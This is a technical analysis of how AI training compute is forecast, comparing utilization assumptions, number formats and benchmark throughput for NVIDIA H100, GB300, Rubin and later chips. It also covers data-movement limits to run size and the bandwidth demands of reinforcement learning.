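The forecast uses the same 40% utilization for a run on half a million H100s in 2024. In an appendix, Epoch AI acknowledges that utilization worsens with scale, so its formula underestimates the number of GPUs needed. The forecast also left out 4-bit training, which was unproven at the time. NVIDIA has since trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format.

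At 40% of the FP8 peak, an H100 delivers 800 TFLOP/s. That is close to NVIDIA's tuned FP8 benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B (822), but about twice what Meta got in production from an H100 in BF16, or what DeepSeek got from an H800 in FP8. The forecast of power demand has a similar problem, because it includes a doubling of efficiency from the move from 16-bit to 8-bit training. In SemiAnalysis's tests of late 2024, FP8 raised H100 throughput by only 32% to 59%. With a gain of 50% instead of 100%, the forecast for the 2030 run would rise from 6 GW to 8 GW.

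For models that already exist, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two methods. The preferred method calculates the number of operations from the model's size and training data, which requires no assumption about utilization. The other multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak throughput in the run's number format and by a utilization rate, typically 30–50% for large runs. If the developer gives no rate, Epoch AI takes one from comparable models of the same period. An earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended 30% for large language models.

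Even 30% is too high for some recent MoE runs. Assuming 40% would give 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for each of Beam's GB300s, 3.5 times the 287 they averaged over the whole run. For Trinity Large, the estimate would be four times too high. Epoch AI considers the usual uncertainty about utilization small enough for its "Confident" label, which means a 90% interval of threefold either way. Both errors would fall outside that interval. Counting operations avoids the problem for these two models because their developers published the parameter and token counts, but frontier labs often publish neither.

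There is little evidence that utilization rises or falls steadily over time. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI found that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, but left it out of the analysis because only 22 models had usable figures.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput by the H100's. It applies no utilization rate and warns that real performance can diverge from the specifications. By this measure, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s and a Rubin GPU as 8.8.

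NVIDIA's benchmarks allow a rough check of the measure. A GB300 delivered 3.2 times the H100's FP8 throughput on Llama 3.1 405B and 4.5 times on DeepSeek-V3, so the measure understates the GB300's value for training. Rubin's estimated 2,800 to 3,200 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 is 7.6 to 8.7 times the H100's 368, close to the 8.8 that the ratings imply. The match is partly luck, because newer software and a larger NVLink domain made up for Rubin using less of its peak than the GB300 does.

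Other forecasters use BF16 throughput. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, rates Blackwell chips at 2.5 PFLOP/s each and estimates that 400,000 to 500,000 of them could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That corresponds to roughly 100 days at 40% utilization. At Beam's average throughput, 450,000 chips would deliver about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

### A million GPUs for 100 days

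The choice of method matters even more for Rubin, whose peaks differ so much between formats. Suppose a developer has one million GPUs for 100 days:

1,000,000 × 100 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^12 GPU-seconds

With H100s at the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta reached on Llama 3 405B, the result is

8.64 × 10^12 × 400 × 10^12 = 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

Meta's MFU was about 40%. Applying the same 40% to Rubin's NVFP4 training peak gives 14 PFLOP/s per GPU:

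8.64 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 35 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Starting from measured speeds gives a much lower figure. The GB300's best DeepSeek-V3 benchmark is 1,640 TFLOP/s, and Rubin was about twice as fast as the GB300 on that model in MLPerf:

8.64 × 10^12 × 1,640 × 10^12 × 2 = 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP

The two estimates for Rubin differ by a factor of more than four. The next table also shows 40% of each of the chip's other peaks.

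| Assumption for Rubin | TFLOP/s per GPU | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the NVFP4 peak | 14,000 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 40% of the FP8 peak | 7,000 | 6.0 × 10^28 |
| GB300 benchmark, doubled | 3,280 | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| 40% of the BF16 peak | 1,600 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

A production run is usually slower than a benchmark, but the size of the discount varies. Beam ran at about half the speed of a comparable benchmark and Meta's Llama 3 run at 75%, while DeepSeek's run was slightly faster than NVIDIA's benchmark. Taking 75%, together with the 90% goodput that Meta reported as its minimum, gives

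2.8 × 10^28 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP

With Beam's average over executed steps and its 77% goodput, the result would be only 0.9 × 10^28. The H100 figure already comes from a production run, so it needs adjusting only for goodput, which lowers it to 3.1 × 10^27. A million Rubins would then do about six times as much training as a million H100s, although Rubin's NVFP4 peak is 35 times the H100's BF16 peak. Part of this difference comes from comparing an MoE model with a dense one.

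These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The next table shows how far each assumption could move the result.

| Assumption | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peak to which a 40% MFU applies | BF16 to NVFP4 | 8.8 times |
| Model and format (GB300 benchmarks) | DeepSeek-V3 in MXFP8 to Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4 | 2.2 times |
| Production speed as a share of the benchmark | 50% to 100% | 2 times |
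| Later software improvements | None to 50% | 1.5 times |
| Goodput | 77% to 96% | 1.2 times |
| Rubin's gain over the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 to 2 | 1.2 times |

The choice of peak matters by far the most. A forecaster who starts from delivered throughput avoids that choice and faces only the smaller uncertainties in the other rows. The weakness of this approach is that the measurements come from clusters of only 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

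### How data movement limits the size of a run

Throughput per GPU may fall if the number of GPUs grows a thousandfold. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run can get before this decline should begin. They simulated three-month runs on clusters of GPUs that never fail, and searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the GPUs. On H100s, MFU drops below their cutoff of 80% of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for MoE models. Beyond 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of GPUs could finish a dense run in three months.

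Utilization falls because a larger run has to fit more training steps into the same time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found to be the best use of compute. A model with 10 times as many parameters then needs 10 times as many tokens and 100 times the compute. At the same batch size, the run also has 10 times as many steps. Finishing in the same time takes 100 times as many GPUs, so each GPU gets only a tenth as much work per step.

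Smaller pieces of work require more data movement per FLOP. When an H100 multiplies two square 8-bit matrices, the HBM traffic takes longer than the arithmetic unless the matrices are at least about 900 on a side. For Rubin in FP8, the threshold is about 1,370. Dividing the work more finely among GPUs also makes them exchange more partial results for the same arithmetic, and the network between servers usually becomes the tightest limit.

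According to the paper's simplified formulas, doubling HBM bandwidth alone would raise the efficient limit fourfold, and doubling network bandwidth alone would raise it sixteenfold, unless latency becomes the constraint. Doubling peak compute without improving either would cut the limit to a sixteenth. This is why the H100's limit for dense models is slightly lower than the A100's 3 × 10^28 FLOP. H100s still train faster than the same number of A100s, but their efficiency starts to fall at a smaller run size.

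Latency, the minimum delay before a result is available, sets the upper limit. Each matrix product in a layer has to wait for the one before it, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the shortest possible time at about 9 microseconds per product, including communication. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* applies this to a model with 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens. Each layer has two products in each direction:

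shortest step = 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

steps in 90 days = 7.78 million seconds ÷ 4.3 milliseconds = 1.8 billion

tokens = 1.8 billion × 4 million = 7.2 × 10^15

parameters = 7.2 × 10^15 ÷ 20 = 3.6 × 10^14

compute = 6 × 3.6 × 10^14 × 7.2 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Rounding gives the published figure of 2 × 10^31. Lower latency, a longer run, larger batches or fewer layers would raise this limit, but more bandwidth would not.

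Batch size is the weakest of these assumptions. In the simplified formulas, both limits grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and the efficient limit assumes 4 million tokens and 100 layers. Llama 3 405B used 16 million tokens and 126 layers, which would raise the limits tenfold. It also trained on about 38 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which would halve them, because training a smaller model for longer takes more steps. Together, these differences raise the efficient limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 to about 10^29 FLOP. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 50 million tokens or more.

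Beyond a critical batch size, adding tokens to each batch does little to reduce the number of steps, so the run wastes compute. How quickly this critical size grows with the model is an open question, and a direct test would take millions of GPUs. The answer greatly affects the results. Epoch AI reports that a scaling rule published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 would delay the fall in utilization to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. An earlier rule from DeepSeek would delay it to 3 × 10^33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

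Better networks would also raise the efficient limit. In the simulation, connecting every H100 at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP for dense models, and cutting all latencies tenfold as well raises it to 5 × 10^31. Rubin goes partway by connecting GPUs in 72-GPU NVLink domains, but in FP8 it has less HBM bandwidth per FLOP than the H100, which tends to lower the limit.

The million-GPU example for Rubin, at 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, is close to the H100's original threshold, so a moderate loss of utilization from scale is plausible but far from certain. Epoch AI's forecast keeps utilization at 40% for its 2030 run, even though that run is ten times the threshold. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends mostly on batch sizes and networks, and less on HBM.

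### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

NVIDIA plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* describes a package with four processor dies instead of Rubin's two, 1,024 GB of HBM4E and 32 TB/s of bandwidth. Wccftech reports 5,000 PFLOP/s of FP8 training compute and 4.6 PB/s of HBM bandwidth for a system of 144 GPUs (576 dies). The table compares these announced figures with those of the Rubin that shipped.

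| | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak, PFLOP/s | 17.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 times |
| Bandwidth, TB/s | 19.2 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Capacity, GB | 288 | 1,024 | 3.6 times |
| Bytes per thousand FLOP, FP8 | 1.1 | 0.92 | −16% |
| Capacity per PFLOP/s, FP8, GB | 16.5 | 29.5 | +79% |

Rubin Ultra's published 4-bit rating of 100 PFLOP/s is for inference. If its training peak were 70% of that, as on Rubin, memory bandwidth would fall again, from Rubin's 0.55 bytes per thousand FLOP in NVFP4 to 0.46. Memory capacity per FLOP would rise, reversing much of the drop between the GB300 and Rubin.

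The memory figures could still change, as Rubin's did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* gives 1,200 PFLOP/s of FP8 training compute for a Rubin rack. With the 13 TB/s per GPU announced at the time, that is 0.78 bytes per thousand FLOP. The chip shipped with a ratio of 1.1 because its bandwidth rose by almost half and its FP8 peak by only 5%.

Power may limit the benefit of Rubin Ultra more than memory does. Its peak per GPU would be double Rubin's, but Tom's Hardware gives its power as 3,600 watts per GPU, compared with 1,800 for Rubin, so the peak per watt would stay the same. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, replacing Rubin with Rubin Ultra would halve the number of GPUs without raising the total peak. A forecast based on available power would therefore show almost no gain unless utilization improved, even though one based on GPU counts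 would show compute per chip doubling.

Utilization might improve, since fewer, larger GPUs have less data to exchange over the network. NVIDIA is also enlarging the NVLink domain. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe a Rubin Ultra NVL576 and a Feynman NVL1152 that each span several racks.

The Feynman generation is due in 2028. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* lists custom HBM and eighth-generation NVLink, but details of the memory are still to come. We can't calculate Feynman's bandwidth per FLOP without figures for its memory bandwidth and peak FLOP/s.

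### Reinforcement learning and the demand for bandwidth

All the estimates so far are for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic, or more if the developer discards some answers.

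Generation takes a larger share of the time because the chip reloads the weights for each new token. When the chip generates 32 answers at once, ZeroEntropy's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)* puts the ceiling on compute throughput at about 11% of the H100's peak. The same calculation for Rubin in FP8 gives 7%, which is 64 FLOP per byte divided by the chip's peak ratio of 911 FLOP per byte.

Assume that Rubin trains at 18% of its FP8 peak, as estimated for DeepSeek-V3, and generates text at 5%. For each active parameter and token, the time is proportional to

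generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

training: 6 ÷ 0.18 = 33

Generation would take 55% of the time, and utilization over the whole process would be 8 ÷ 73, or 11%. A forecast that used the 18% from pretraining would overstate the compute by about two-thirds. If HBM bandwidth limits generation but not training, doubling the bandwidth would speed up the whole process by 38%, compared with 29% from doubling the speed of training alone.

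Developers can reduce this dependence on bandwidth by generating many more answers at once, since no user is waiting for them. The chip then generates more tokens each time it loads the weights. But each answer needs its own stored attention keys and values, which take up memory and have to be reread for each token. Rubin Ultra's extra memory capacity could therefore help reinforcement learning more than one would expect from its bandwidth. Extra bandwidth doesn't guarantee a matching speedup either, as Rubin's 1.4-fold gain in MLPerf's reinforcement learning test showed.

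In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced an index that rates chips for inference by their memory and communication as well as their FLOP/s. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecast for a training run with a large share of reinforcement learning could also treat generation separately, using one throughput for generating text and another for training on it.
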